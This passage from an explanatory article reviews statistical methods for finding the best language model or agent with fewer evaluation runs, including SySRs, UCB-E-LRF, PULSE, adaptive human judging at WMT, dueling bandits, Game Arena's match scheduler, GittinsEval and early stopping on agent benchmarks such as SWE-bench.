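Successive rejects combines easily with shared tasks because its schedule already gives all surviving agents the same number of runs. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) describes it as still competitive with newer algorithms. In *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026) use the same questions for all survivors and call the method synchronized successive rejects, or SySRs.

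In each phase, the tester gives every surviving model the same new questions, then drops the one with the lowest score. All survivors have answered the same set, so the difference between two models' averages equals the average of their paired differences. The tester can therefore rank the models by plain averages, without estimating correlations or tuning parameters.

The method's guarantee improves as the models become more similar in which questions they get right. Bernstein's inequality shows why this should be so. The probability that a rival is level with the best model or ahead of it after t shared questions is at most

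exp(−t·gap²/(2v + (2/3)·gap·(1 + gap))),

where v is the variance of the paired difference. The smaller v is, the faster the bound falls. In the final phase of the eight-agent example, Agents 1 and 2 have 540 runs each. The bound on ranking them wrongly is 23% with independent results and 6% with a correlation of 0.5, and the actual probabilities are about 4% and 0.7%.

Lyu and colleagues compared SySRs with other methods on 15 standard language-model benchmarks. SySRs had the lowest average error rate, though not necessarily the lowest on every benchmark. It also needed the smallest worst-case budget to identify the best model reliably.

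They also report that SySRs can reduce the testing needed to find the best model by a factor of three, but their plain-language summary doesn't name the method they compared it with. If they compared it with the same algorithm on separate questions, a threefold reduction would require a correlation of about two thirds, which is plausible for language models on a quiz. If they compared it with uniform allocation, part of the reduction comes from dropping weak models.

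Agent benchmarks may be too small for the full schedule. With 165 GAIA questions, the last two agents would run out of new tasks long before reaching 540 runs. Further runs would repeat tasks, which would reduce only the noise from variation between runs of the same task.

### UCB-E-LRF: predicting the missing scores

If models tend to pass and fail the same questions, the tester can also try to predict results without running them. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) treats the test as a table with a row for each candidate, a column for each question and most entries missing. Low-rank factorization gives each row and column a short list of numbers, chosen so that their products approximate the known entries, and uses the same products to predict the missing ones. At rank 1, each candidate has one number, roughly its ability,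 and each question has one for how easy it is. If a table of 205 prompts and 784 questions followed this pattern exactly, as few as 988 of its 160,720 entries could be enough to reconstruct the rest.

Real tables only roughly follow the pattern, so the algorithm also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm is called UCB-E-LRF because it adds low-rank factorization to UCB-E.

1. Fill in 5% of the table at random.
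2. Fit 64 factorizations, each with some of the known entries left out. Use their average as the prediction for each missing entry, and their spread as its uncertainty.
3. Give each candidate an index equal to its average over known and predicted scores, plus a bonus for uncertainty.
4. Take the candidate with the highest index and run it on the questions where its predictions are least certain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget is gone, then name the candidate with the highest average over known and predicted scores.

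Zhou and colleagues tested UCB-E and UCB-E-LRF in replay studies, which gradually reveal results from a completed table. The six tables each covered between 103 and 205 candidates and were built from grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), questions about everyday physics (PIQA) and AlpacaEval, where a judge model scores open-ended answers. Every algorithm ran 50 times per table. On AlpacaEval without its dominant model, both adaptive algorithms found the best candidate every time with 8% of the table, while the non-adaptive baselines needed 80–90%. One of those baselines ran all candidates on the same questions, so pairing alone did not give the savings that came from moving runs away from weak candidates.

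"On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation" claims that the best candidate can be found with 5–15% of the resources needed to evaluate every candidate on every question, which is the least efficient alternative. This early result depends on the test conditions. A choice counted as correct if it was within 0.1 or 1 percentage point of the best, depending on the measure, or if McNemar's test found no significant difference between the two. On the hardest table, perfect precision required more than 20% of the entries. The candidates in the model comparisons on GSM8K and PIQA ranged from GPT-2 to models like Mistral-7B. All of them are small and old by now, and none was an agent with tools.

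Predicting scores didn't always help either. On the easier tables, plain UCB-E needed to evaluate 2–3 percentage points less of the table than UCB-E-LRF. On the two prompt-selection tables, where many prompts scored almost the same, UCB-E-LRF needed about 10 points less. Most of that advantage came from choosing questions whose predicted scores were uncertain. A version that used the predictions only to estimate scores, and drew its questions at random, did much worse on the hard GSM8K table.

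Later comparisons have been less favourable to UCB-E-LRF. Xie and colleagues found that their own method generally matched or beat UCB-E, UCB-E-LRF and SySRs at small budgets, with far less computation than UCB-E-LRF. Tolochinsky and colleagues tested a version that, like UCB-E-LRF, estimates each score by treating predictions as results. It did worse than plain UCB-E at every budget. But this version chose its questions at random, so it lacked the part of UCB-E-LRF that Zhou and colleagues had found most valuable, and the result doesn't show how the complete method would have done.

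The result does show the danger of trusting predictions. If the factorization predicts a score 4 points too high on the questions a model hasn't answered, that error stays in the model's estimate until the tester has run most of those questions.

### PULSE: correcting the predictions

Tolochinsky and colleagues proposed PULSE, a method that uses such predictions without inheriting their errors. It also chooses which model to run next with UCB-E, but it draws questions at random from those the model hasn't answered yet and uses each new result to correct the predictions for the rest.

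PULSE makes its predictions with a factorization that estimates the log-odds of a pass. It learns the numbers describing each question from older models' complete results and then keeps them fixed. During the test, it updates only the numbers describing the new models.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model has passed 14 of the 20 it has answered. The predictions for the other 80 add up to 60 passes, but the model would pass 56, so its true score is 70%. Adding 14 and 60 gives 74%, which is 4 points too high. PULSE runs one of the 80 questions, chosen at random, subtracts the prediction from the actual result and multiplies the difference by 80. This correction varies widely from question to question. If the prediction was 0.9 and the model fails, it is −72. But its average over the 80 questions is exactly 56 − 60 = −4, so the corrected estimate is 70% on average.

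In general, if the benchmark has n questions and the model has yet to answer u of them, the estimate after one more run is

(1/n)·[passes so far + λ·(sum of the u predictions) + u·(actual result − λ·prediction)],

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The predictions cancel on average whatever their quality, so the estimate is unbiased, provided that the tester fixes λ and the predictions before seeing the new result. PULSE averages these one-step estimates over all the times it has selected the model, which evens out the extreme corrections. In the experiments it also drew 64 questions at a time.

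The weight determines how much the predictions reduce the variance. The ideal value is the covariance between predictions and actual results on the unanswered questions, divided by the variance of the predictions. It multiplies the variance of the correction by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between predictions and results, so r = 0.7 removes about half. This value depends on results that the tester doesn't have yet, so PULSE approximates it from past data:

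λ = 1 − (sum of predictions × average past correction)/(u × sum of squared predictions),

cut off at 0 and 1.

Tolochinsky and colleagues designed this rule to give uninformative predictions a weight close to zero, but the formula doesn't ensure that. It reduces the weight λ only when past corrections were positive on average, meaning the weighted predictions were too low. In the example above the predictions are too high, so at full weight the average correction is negative and λ stays at 1. The rule also doesn't measure whether the predictions distinguish hard questions from easy ones. The estimate remains unbiased, but poor predictions can make it noisier than an estimate that uses no predictions.

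Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on the recorded results of 4,400 models on six benchmarks with 21,500 questions. They used the older half of the models to learn about the questions and the newer 2,200 as candidates. One test used the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and the other combined the remaining five benchmarks. They also built harder and easier contests among 1,000 strong models, with the top two about 1, 2 or 3 points apart, and repeated each test 500 times. To name the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E.

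That saving is the best case, measured against an algorithm that ignores all similarity between models. The published comparison doesn't include SySRs or successive halving. PULSE also learned from thousands of older models' answers to the same questions. A developer who compares eight agents on newly written tasks has no such records, but doesn't need them to test all eight on the same tasks.

### What the PULSE theorems guarantee

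Tolochinsky and colleagues first prove a bound for one model at one fixed step of the test. The probability that the model has had exactly K selections by then and that its estimate is off by at least ε is at most

2·exp(−K·ε²/(2s² + 4ε/3)),

where s² is an upper limit on the average variance of the one-step estimates. After 1,000 selections with s² = 0.21, roughly the variance for a 70% model without predictions, an error allowance of 5% gives a radius of 4.2 points. If predictions halve the variance, the radius is 3.0 points. The bound holds although the predictions keep changing and the questions come without replacement. But the tester has to know s² in advance, and it depends on answers the model hasn't given yet.

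They also argue that PULSE's intervals are no wider, up to a constant factor, than those based on observed results alone. The lemma behind this compares the variance from PULSE's latest draw with the total variance of an ordinary average, which isn't a like-for-like comparison. PULSE's running average gives early, less informed estimates the same weight as later ones, so it doesn't become exact as the model completes the benchmark. When a model has answered 90% of the questions, the running average without predictions has nearly four times the variance of the plain observed score. Predictions would need a correlation of about 0.85 with the actual results to make up for this. The loss is small early in a test, when most adaptive decisions take place.

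The bound for a fixed step also doesn't justify stopping when the results look good, because it doesn't account for repeated checks. A second theorem adds up bounds on the chance of error over all models and all numbers of selections within a preset budget to give a minimum probability of naming the best model. But with the exploration setting used in the experiments (a = 1), this minimum is below zero, because the term for a single model's first selection is already at least 1.7. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in those tests, and PULSE's success in them is an empirical finding.

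Adding up the error allowances in the same way could also give intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops, but they would be wider. If the allowance shrinks with the square of the number of selections, the radius after 1,000 selections grows from 3.0 points to about 7.5.

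## What changes when people judge the outputs or runs differ in price?

The methods so far assume that a program marks each run as a pass or a failure and that all runs cost the same. Translations, summaries and reports often need a human judge, whose time can cost far more than the model's. Many judges find it easier to pick the better of two outputs than to score each one. Even when a program marks the runs, one agent's runs can cost 200 times as much as another's, as in HAL's results on GAIA.

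### Concentrating human judgments on the leaders

WMT is an annual machine-translation contest in which people score the output of about 20 systems for each language pair. Normally they score every system on every text. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing which system to score next based on the scores so far. All systems go through the texts in the same order, so people score the chosen system on the first text for which it has no score.

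Their goal lies between naming the best agent and ranking all of them, because they want the ranking to be right near the top and care less about the bottom. They measure success with a weighted version of Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = (sum over pairs of wᵢ·wⱼ·sᵢⱼ)/(sum over pairs of wᵢ·wⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if the test puts agents i and j in the right order and −1 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is one divided by the square of agent i's rank. Swapping the top two agents therefore counts 784 times as much as swapping the seventh and eighth.

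Their simplest successful rule starts with five texts for every system. After that, each system's chance of getting the next judgment is inversely proportional to its current rank. With the eight agents and 2,400 runs, if the observed ranking were right throughout, Agent 1 would get about 880 runs, Agent 2 about 440 and Agent 8 about 110. If results were independent, Agent 1 would then finish ahead of Agent 2 about 97% of the time, compared with 90% under uniform allocation. Unlike successive halving, this rule doesn't need a budget set in advance and never permanently eliminates an agent.

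Zouhar and colleagues prove that it is optimal to sample each agent in proportion to the square root of its weight, which for these weights is one divided by the agent's rank. But the proof replaces ranking errors with a simpler quantity, the sum of each agent's weight times the variance of its average. That sum doesn't include the gaps between agents, so the recommended shares are the same whether the leader is 1 point ahead or 30.

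A second rule, confusion minimization, does take the observed differences into account. For each pair, the tester estimates the probability that the current order is right as

P = Φ(observed difference/standard error of the difference),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The tester then recalculates P as if one of the two agents had one more score and the same average, which makes the standard error slightly smaller. The next judgment goes to the agent for which the increases in P, multiplied by the weights of both agents and added up over all rivals, are largest.

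If the leader is far ahead, P is already close to 1 and another score adds almost nothing. If two averages are exactly equal, P stays at 0.5 however many scores the tester adds. For given numbers of scores, the increase is largest when the difference is about one standard error. This stops the tester from spending a lot on a near-tie that more scores are unlikely to settle. With pass/fail results, however, equal averages are common after five runs and can easily occur when one agent is better.

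Zouhar and colleagues replayed both rules on 37 WMT contests from 2023 to 2025. The contests averaged 15 systems and 570 texts each, with about 290,000 human scores in total. The table shows averages over many budgets and 100 repetitions.

| Method | Weighted correlation | Ordinary Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Successive halving | 0.937 | 0.834 |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 |
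| Confusion minimization | 0.950 | 0.881 |
| Sampling by inverse rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |

A weighted correlation of 0.924 means about 3.8% of the total weight belongs to pairs in the wrong order. Sampling by inverse rank reduces this to about 2.5%, a third less, but ranks the whole field slightly less accurately, as the second column shows. Successive rejects did almost as well as both new rules. Even a comparison algorithm that knew the final ranking and looked one judgment ahead reached only 0.951.

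A replay can't show how human judges react to an adaptive test. As the test goes on, judges increasingly see output from the best systems and may become stricter. The leaders' later scores would then be too low compared with the scores weaker systems received at the start. Zouhar and colleagues warn of this drift but leave it to be addressed in the design of the scoring instructions. They also report that WMT's 2026 contest has adopted adaptive sampling for its human evaluation.

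### Why the order of tasks matters

In a uniform test, all agents do the same tasks, so the order of the tasks doesn't affect the final comparison. In an adaptive test, a weak agent may do only the first 50 tasks while the leader does 400. If the tasks are in random order, both averages estimate the same thing. But the weak agent's average is too low if the hardest tasks come first and too high if the easiest do.

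Suppose a benchmark has 200 hard tasks and 200 easy ones, and two equally good agents each pass 30% of the hard tasks and 90% of the easy ones, for a true pass rate of 60%. If the hard tasks come first and one agent has done only those, it appears 30 points worse than the other, which has done all 400. If the easy tasks come first, it appears 30 points better.

Developers may want to avoid a random task order because hard tasks often separate strong agents better than easy ones, and cheap tasks allow more runs for the same money. But cheap tasks tend to be short and easy, so starting with the cheapest would probably have much the same effect as starting with the easiest.

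To correct for task order, Zouhar and colleagues use an additive model,

score of agent i on task x = quality of agent i + easiness of task x + noise.

The tester fits the qualities and easiness values by least squares, predicts the scores for the tasks each agent hasn't done, and averages each agent's scores over the full list. In the example, the first agent did as well as the second on the hard tasks, so the model predicts it would also pass 90% of the easy ones. Both agents then average 60%.

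The table below shows the weighted correlations on the WMT data. The last column is for texts ordered by difficulty divided by judging time. Zouhar and colleagues estimated difficulty from automatic quality scores, so they didn't need human scores to set the order.

| Method | Random order | Easy first | Hard first | Most difficulty per unit of cost first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.928 | 0.942 |
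| Successive rejects, plain averages | 0.949 | 0.749 | 0.948 | 0.930 |
| Successive rejects, additive model | 0.950 | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Inverse rank, plain averages | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.939 | 0.949 |
| Inverse rank, additive model | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.951 | 0.962 |

Starting with easy texts distorted the ranking much more than starting with hard ones, probably because the agents with few runs are mostly weak. Hard texts lower their scores further, which leaves the ranking roughly intact, while easy texts can lift them above the leaders. In successive rejects, each cut is still a fair comparison because the remaining agents have all done the same texts. But agents dropped early keep their inflated scores, which distorts the final ranking.

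The additive model repaired most of this damage, but it assumes that an easier task raises every agent's score by the same amount, which is impossible for pass rates near 100%. Suppose a third agent passes 55% of the hard tasks and 95% of the easy ones, for a true pass rate of 75%. If it has done only the hard tasks, where it is 25 points ahead of the others, the model predicts that it would pass 115% of the easy ones. Its estimated pass rate is then 85%, 10 points too high. Adding the effects on the log-odds scale instead, as PULSE does, would predict 96% for the easy tasks and about 76% overall.

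For a developer with pass/fail tasks, a random order shared by all agents is the safer choice. The best combination in the table improves on it only from 0.951 to 0.962 and requires good estimates of difficulty and cost before the test.

### Choosing between two outputs

When judges compare two outputs directly, the data consist of wins and losses. Let p(i, j) be the probability that agent i beats agent j. A Condorcet winner is an agent that beats every other agent more than half the time. There may not be one, because preferences can form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

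Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found such a circle in data on image-related questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro more often than not, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every other model in the comparison, so it was the Condorcet winner. Every dataset they examined had a Condorcet winner.

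Methods that choose the next pair adaptively are called dueling bandits. If there is a Condorcet winner, a single losing match-up is enough to rule an agent out, and the opponent doesn't have to be the best agent. To rule out agent m as cheaply as possible, the tester looks for the opponent n that beats it and has the largest value of

kl(p(m, n), 0.5)/(cₘ + cₙ),

where the numerator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even contest, or the evidence per duel, and the denominator is what it costs to run both agents. With eight agents, the tester needs seven such match-ups, one for each loser, instead of all 28 pairs.

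Gharat and colleagues illustrate this with three agents. Agent 1 beats Agent 2 in 63% of duels and Agent 3 in 65%. Agent 2 beats Agent 3 in 60%. Agents 2 and 3 cost one unit per output, while Agent 1's cost varies. For a permitted error of 1%, their formulas imply these minimum numbers of duels.

| Plan | Duels 1–2 | Duels 1–3 | Duels 2–3 | Cost if Agent 1 costs 4 | Cost if Agent 1 costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
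| Ignoring prices | 94 | 70 | 0 | 820 | 3,290 |
| Using prices | 94 | 0 | 160 | 790 | 2,200 |

Duels with Agent 1 give clearer evidence against Agent 3 than duels with Agent 2 do, but each one costs more. When Agent 1 costs more than about 3.5 units, ruling out Agent 3 is cheaper with duels against Agent 2, even though it takes more of them. The saving is 4% when Agent 1 costs 4 units and 33% when it costs 19.

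The win probabilities are unknown at the start, so Gharat and colleagues adapt Track-and-Stop, which estimates the best shares during the test and follows them.

1. Hold one duel between every pair of agents.
2. Use the observed win rates to find the best-value opponent for each apparent loser and calculate how often each pair should meet.
3. Choose the pair that is furthest behind its target, or the least tested pair if it has had too few duels.
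4. For each agent, add up the evidence that it loses to others. Stop when one agent's total is lower than every other agent's by a set threshold, and name that agent.

The guarantees are like those of the original, with total cost in place of the number of runs, but they assume that a Condorcet winner exists.

In simulations based on four Chatbot Arena datasets, the method cost between 2.4% and 5.9% less than the version without price information. The 99.7% intervals for the two versions overlap on all four datasets, so these small savings are uncertain. Choosing pairs adaptively saved much more. Spending the same amount on every pair cost 3.4 and 4.7 times as much on the two datasets with results for that approach.

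The stopping rule also mattered more than prices. A version that chose pairs the same way but used confidence intervals to decide when to stop was cheaper on all four datasets, by at least 40% on three. The simulations used a permitted error rate of one in ten billion, far stricter than any developer needs, so the relative importance of the stopping rule and prices could be different at 5%.

### Scheduling games between agents

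Games produce wins and losses without a human judge. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheduler for Game Arena, a Google DeepMind and Kaggle project in which language-model agents play ten games, including chess, poker and a word-association game. A complete tournament would need many matches between every pair of agents in every game, and more whenever a new model arrives.

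The scheduler relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent one number for strength, θ, and sets

p(i, j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

If one agent is 0.5 stronger than another, it wins 62% of their matches. If the second is also 0.5 stronger than a third, the model predicts that the first beats the third 73% of the time, even if they have never met. Results against common opponents therefore help determine which of two agents is stronger. But one strength number per agent can't represent a circle like the one in the Chatbot Arena data.

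The scheduler starts with a target for each pair, usually 40 matches, half with each agent moving first. About every four minutes it refits the model for each game and calculates the confidence in each pair's order,

q = Φ(estimated difference in strength/its standard error).

The target stays the same up to q = 0.95. Above that, the scheduler multiplies it by 1 − (20·(q − 0.95))³, so a target of 100 falls to 78 at q = 0.98, to 48 at 0.99 and to zero at 1. A pair that has already played 60 matches when q reaches 0.98 therefore gets 18 more. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again and matches can resume.

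Across 39 models, the scheduler used 147,015 matches instead of the 384,200 needed to reach the full target for every pair scheduled, a saving of 61.7%. This cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Closely matched pairs used almost 96% of their full target, and very unequal ones used less than 16%. The saving depends on the targets, which Plomecka and colleagues chose for practical reasons rather than deriving them from a required precision. Doubling the targets would probably make the saving look larger.

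A replay of a complete chess tournament is better evidence. Using 1,462 of the tournament's 6,120 matches, the scheduler put 1.1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% for uniform allocation with the same number. Uniform allocation needed 2.5 times as many matches to do equally well. Plomecka and colleagues made this check only for chess.

The confidence q isn't corrected for repeated checks, so a value of 0.95 doesn't guarantee an error rate below 5%. In simulations, 99.87% of the pairs above that level were in the right order. The deployed version mistakenly counted each match in the two team games as four separate results, which made q too high. In simulations of the word-association game, 1.7% of pairs above 0.95 were in the wrong order with this mistake, compared with 0.3% without it.

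The scheduler is also designed to rank every agent, so it uses as much of the test budget on two closely matched agents at the bottom of the ranking as on two at the top. A developer who needs only the best agent could drop the matches between agents clearly behind the leader.

### When one agent costs more to run than another

Poker accounted for 72.5% of Game Arena's spending but only about 20% of its matches. A poker match costs about $35, roughly ten times the average for the other games, and the scheduler doesn't take this into account. Large price differences between agents matter in the same way, because one run of an expensive agent could cost as much as many runs of a cheap one.

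If two agents' results are independent, a given budget yields the smallest variance in the difference between them when each agent's number of runs is proportional to its standard deviation divided by the square root of its price per run. If their standard deviations are similar, an agent that costs four times as much should get about half as many runs. Suppose Agent 1 costs $4 per run, Agent 2 costs $1, and the budget is $1,500. An equal split gives each agent 300 runs and a standard error of 3.8 points for the difference. With 250 runs of Agent 1 and 500 of Agent 2, the standard error is 3.6 points.

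Even this small gain can disappear when the agents share tasks. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the equal split gives a standard error of 2.7 points, because both agents do all 300 tasks. With plain averages, the unequal split gives a standard error of 2.9 points, because Agent 1 does only half of Agent 2's tasks. Prices matter more when the tester can skip most runs of an expensive agent that is unlikely to win.

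### The Gittins index as the value of more runs

The Gittins index combines an agent's expected score, the uncertainty about that score and the price of testing the agent in a single number. The calculation for each agent assumes that the developer can stop testing it at any time and take an alternative with a known pass rate instead. The index is the lowest pass rate of the alternative at which another batch of runs is no longer worth its price. The developer always tests the agent with the highest index.

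To compare prices with pass rates, the developer first decides how many points of pass rate a dollar is worth. Suppose one last batch of runs costs the equivalent of 1 point and will show that an agent's pass rate is either 80% or 60%, with equal probability. The developer will then choose the better of the agent and the alternative. If the alternative has a pass rate g between 60% and 80%, testing is worth

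0.5·80% + 0.5·g − 1%,

and not testing is worth g. The two are equal at g = 78%, so the agent's index is 78%, although its expected pass rate is only 70%. If the batch costs 4 points, the index falls to 72%. With an alternative at 75%, the developer should therefore run the cheap batch but not the expensive one.

An agent whose last batch will show either 72% or 70% has a higher expected pass rate, 71%, but its index is only 70% if the batch has a price of 1 point. The developer should test the more uncertain agent first, because a good result would change the decision and a bad one would lose only the price of the batch.

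With several batches left, the calculation starts from the last one and works backwards. In their GittinsEval method, Xie and colleagues assume that scores are approximately normally distributed with a known variance. The index is then the current estimate plus or minus an adjustment that depends on the agent's price and how many batches it has completed, but not on its results. A computer can calculate all the adjustments before the test, so choosing the next agent takes only a table lookup.

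In theory, the developer should stop testing when the agent with the highest index has completed the whole benchmark. Under the model's assumptions, this rule gives the best possible trade-off between the winner's score and the cost of testing if the developer may choose only agents with complete results. Because most developers would also accept an agent with partial results, Xie and colleagues add a separate rule for naming the current choice. It selects the agent whose estimated score minus one standard deviation is highest, which penalizes agents with few runs. In one test on GSM8K, the current choice changed 38 times with the penalty and 139 times without it.

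The guarantee doesn't limit the probability of naming the wrong agent. It also requires the agents' results to be independent of each other, so the method doesn't use the correlation between their results on shared tasks.

### GittinsEval compared with UCB-E and UCB-E-LRF

Xie and colleagues report in the summary of their ICML paper that their method usually reached lower simple regret than UCB-E and UCB-E-LRF on GSM8K, PIQA and MMLU, with fewer runs or at lower cost. According to a longer version of the paper, GSM8K had 122 candidates and PIQA had 103, with 1,000 questions in each dataset. The MMLU data covered 57 school and professional subjects, with 1,500 candidates per subject, made by combining 15 models with 100 prompt templates. All the tests replayed completed tables, with a budget of 10% of the full cost.

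GittinsEval often came close to zero simple regret after spending 1–2% of the full cost, and its stopping rule typically ended the test at 1–10%. Its lead over UCB-E and UCB-E-LRF was clearest on MMLU at small budgets. How the methods start may partly explain this lead. At 1–2% of the full cost, UCB-E-LRF was still in its random first stage, while GittinsEval starts with the same assumed average for all candidates and doesn't have to try each one. With 1,500 similar candidates, it can find a good one while leaving many others untested.

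Some of the advantage came from information that a developer wouldn't have. The stronger of two versions started with an assumed average and spread based on the difficulty of the completed tables. The version with a general assumption, centred on 50%, usually did worse. Xie and colleagues also chose the batch sizes and the value of a dollar using tests on the same benchmarks. On GSM8K and PIQA with equal prices, a simpler Bayesian method, Thompson sampling, did about as well as the stronger version.

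The low percentages also depend on having many candidates. On GSM8K, 1% of the table is 1,220 answers, while 2% of the 2,400 runs for eight agents is only 48, or six per agent. The stopping rule also requires at least one agent to complete the benchmark. One agent's answers make up less than 1% of the table when there are 122 candidates, but an eighth of it when there are eight equally expensive agents.

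Finally, the comparison used one fixed price per question for each candidate, taken from published rates. An agent that retries failed steps can cost far more on one task than on the next, so a developer using the index for agents would have to estimate each agent's average price from its runs during the test. The comparison didn't test this.

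## How early can testing stop on real agent benchmarks?

Most of the savings described so far come from quizzes, translations and games. Agent benchmarks have fewer and more expensive tasks, often in groups of very unequal size, so those savings may not carry over. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used published pass/fail records from four agent benchmarks to find out how many tasks two agents must attempt before a tester can say which is better. On SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real bugs in Python projects. On AppWorld they operate apps by writing code, and on tau-bench they use tools to help customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company.

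### When a partial test is sufficient

For each pair of agents, Huang asks whether A's pass rate exceeds B's by more than a threshold of 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. At 0 points, a lead of one task is enough. Huang treats the answer from the complete record as correct, then replays the tasks in at least 500 different orders and checks the result after every 5% of the tasks, up to 95%.

The main decision rule is a bootstrap test. The tester resamples the paired differences observed so far, with replacement, 200 or 500 times. The answer is yes if the observed lead is above the threshold and at most 5% of the resamples put the lead at or below it. The rule for no is the same with the directions reversed. Otherwise, the comparison stays unresolved.

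The tester must also include tasks from every group, where the groups are repositories on SWE-bench, combinations of data split and difficulty on AppWorld, and domains on tau-bench. Each group's share of the tested tasks must at least match its share of the benchmark, with the required number of tasks rounded down and a minimum of one. For example, if a repository holds 10% of the benchmark's tasks, at least 12 of the first 124 tasks tested must come from it.

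A share of the tasks is sufficient if it meets four targets:

- The tester wrongly answers yes in at most 5% of the cases where the correct answer is no.
- The tester wrongly answers no in at most 5% of the cases where the correct answer is yes.
- The tester decides without full coverage in at most 5% of cases.
- At most 25% of comparisons stay unresolved.

The last target is necessary because an unresolved comparison doesn't count as an error, so a tester who never decided anything would meet the other three.

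| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks | Pairs within 5 points | Share needed at 0 points | At 5 points | At 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 18 | 585 | 25 of 153 (16%) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 4 | 278 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 496 | 18 of 78 (23%) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 24 | 300 | 77 of 276 (28%) | not reached by 95% | 55% | 35% |

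(The task numbers for SWE-bench are the median number that both agents in a pair attempted.)

The error rate never exceeded 1.4% when Huang varied the random seeds and the number of bootstrap samples. Unresolved comparisons delayed stopping on the two SWE-bench benchmarks. With a quarter of the tasks, the rule already met the error and coverage targets on both, but left 56% of comparisons unresolved on Lite and 94% on Verified.

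### Why SWE-bench needs so many more tasks

The benchmarks with more pairs of closely scored agents needed a larger share of their tasks before testing could stop. On Lite, 28% of pairs are within 5 points of each other and only 25% may stay unresolved, so testing must separate some of these close pairs.

Comparisons between close agents can stay unresolved even after nearly all the tasks have been run, because the bootstrap treats the observed tasks as a sample from an unlimited pool. Suppose one agent leads by eight tasks after 285 of Lite's 300, and the two agents disagree on 20% of tasks. About 16% of the bootstrap samples would then show no lead, which is too many to resolve the comparison. Yet the chance that the last 15 tasks erase the lead is less than one in 10,000. Huang tried one rule that accounts for the shrinking number of remaining tasks, but it uses a Hoeffding-type bound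 and was so conservative that it met the targets only on AppWorld, at 75%. A correction using the observed variance would probably have done much better.

A higher threshold helps on Lite because the tester can settle close pairs quickly. If two agents are 2 points apart, for example, the tester can soon establish that neither is 10 points better than the other. For a developer, using a higher threshold is much the same as accepting any agent within a tolerance of the best.

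The gaps between agents don't explain the result for SWE-bench Verified. About 69% of its pairs are more than 10 points apart, almost the same as AppWorld's 71%. If two agents disagree on a quarter of the tasks, a 10-point lead would pass the bootstrap test about three times in four after 124 tasks. The test alone should therefore leave at most about half the pairs unresolved at that point, but 94% were unresolved. The required share also stays at 90% for all three thresholds, which would be odd if close pairs were the main obstacle.

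The coverage rule is the more likely cause. It is very strict, since its minimum task counts for each group add up to almost the whole partial test. After a quarter of the tasks, run in random order, coverage failed in 99.96% of cases on both Lite and AppWorld. SWE-bench Verified has 12 repositories, while tau-bench has only three domains. Huang links the unresolved comparisons on Verified to variation between tasks and repositories, and reports that running 90% of the tasks instead of 75% improved coverage enough to meet the target. On Lite, lowering each repository's minimum by one task was enough to make 75% sufficient at the 0-point threshold.

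The share of tasks needed also depends on the decision rule. On AppWorld, it is 10% if the bootstrap rule allows 10% of samples on the wrong side, and 25% if the rule allows 2%. McNemar's exact test raises the share to 25% for AppWorld, 35% for tau-bench and 95% for Verified. The tau-bench results come from just six pairs of agents, so one pair could change them.

### Pairs of agents are not a race

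Huang studied pairs of agents that attempted the same tasks, up to a preset share of the tasks. The replay never drops an agent or gives more runs to close contenders, so it doesn't measure how much testing a racing algorithm would save.

After running 15% of the AppWorld tasks, or about 88, a developer may still be unable to name the best of 18 agents. About 21% of the 153 pairwise comparisons are unresolved at that point, mostly the close ones, and the comparison between the top two agents may well be among them. But a developer who wants only the best agent can ignore most of the pairs, because only comparisons with the leader matter. A race could therefore drop weak agents after about 88 tasks and use the saved runs on the leaders.

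### Removing luck from the results

Another way to stop earlier is to make each result less noisy. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) does this for language-model agents playing two-player poker, where each hand costs between $0.07 and $0.30 and the cards largely determine the winner. It combines AIVAT, an existing correction for luck, with confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the tester checks the results.

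After a hand, the tester reviews each card dealt and each random choice the agent made. A value model estimates the agent's expected winnings after each possible outcome. Suppose these average 2 big blinds (BB, the unit of betting) over all the possible next cards, but are 9 BB after the card actually dealt. The tester then subtracts 7 BB from the agent's result for the hand. These corrections average zero even if the value model is poor, as long as the tester knows the probabilities and fixes the model before the hand, though the model can learn from earlier hands.

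Across 71,439 recorded hands played by 15 agent configurations, the correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Li and colleagues then compared how many hands each version of the results needed to reach an interval of ±1 BB per hand. They used two kinds of confidence sequence, both with a stated error rate of 5%.

| | Asymptotic sequence | Empirical-Bernstein sequence |
|---|---|---|
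| Hands needed without correction, divided by hands needed with it (median) | 74 | 1.4 |
| False positives, average over corrected and uncorrected results | 7.1% | 0.01% |
| False positives, corrected results only | 12.4% | not reported |
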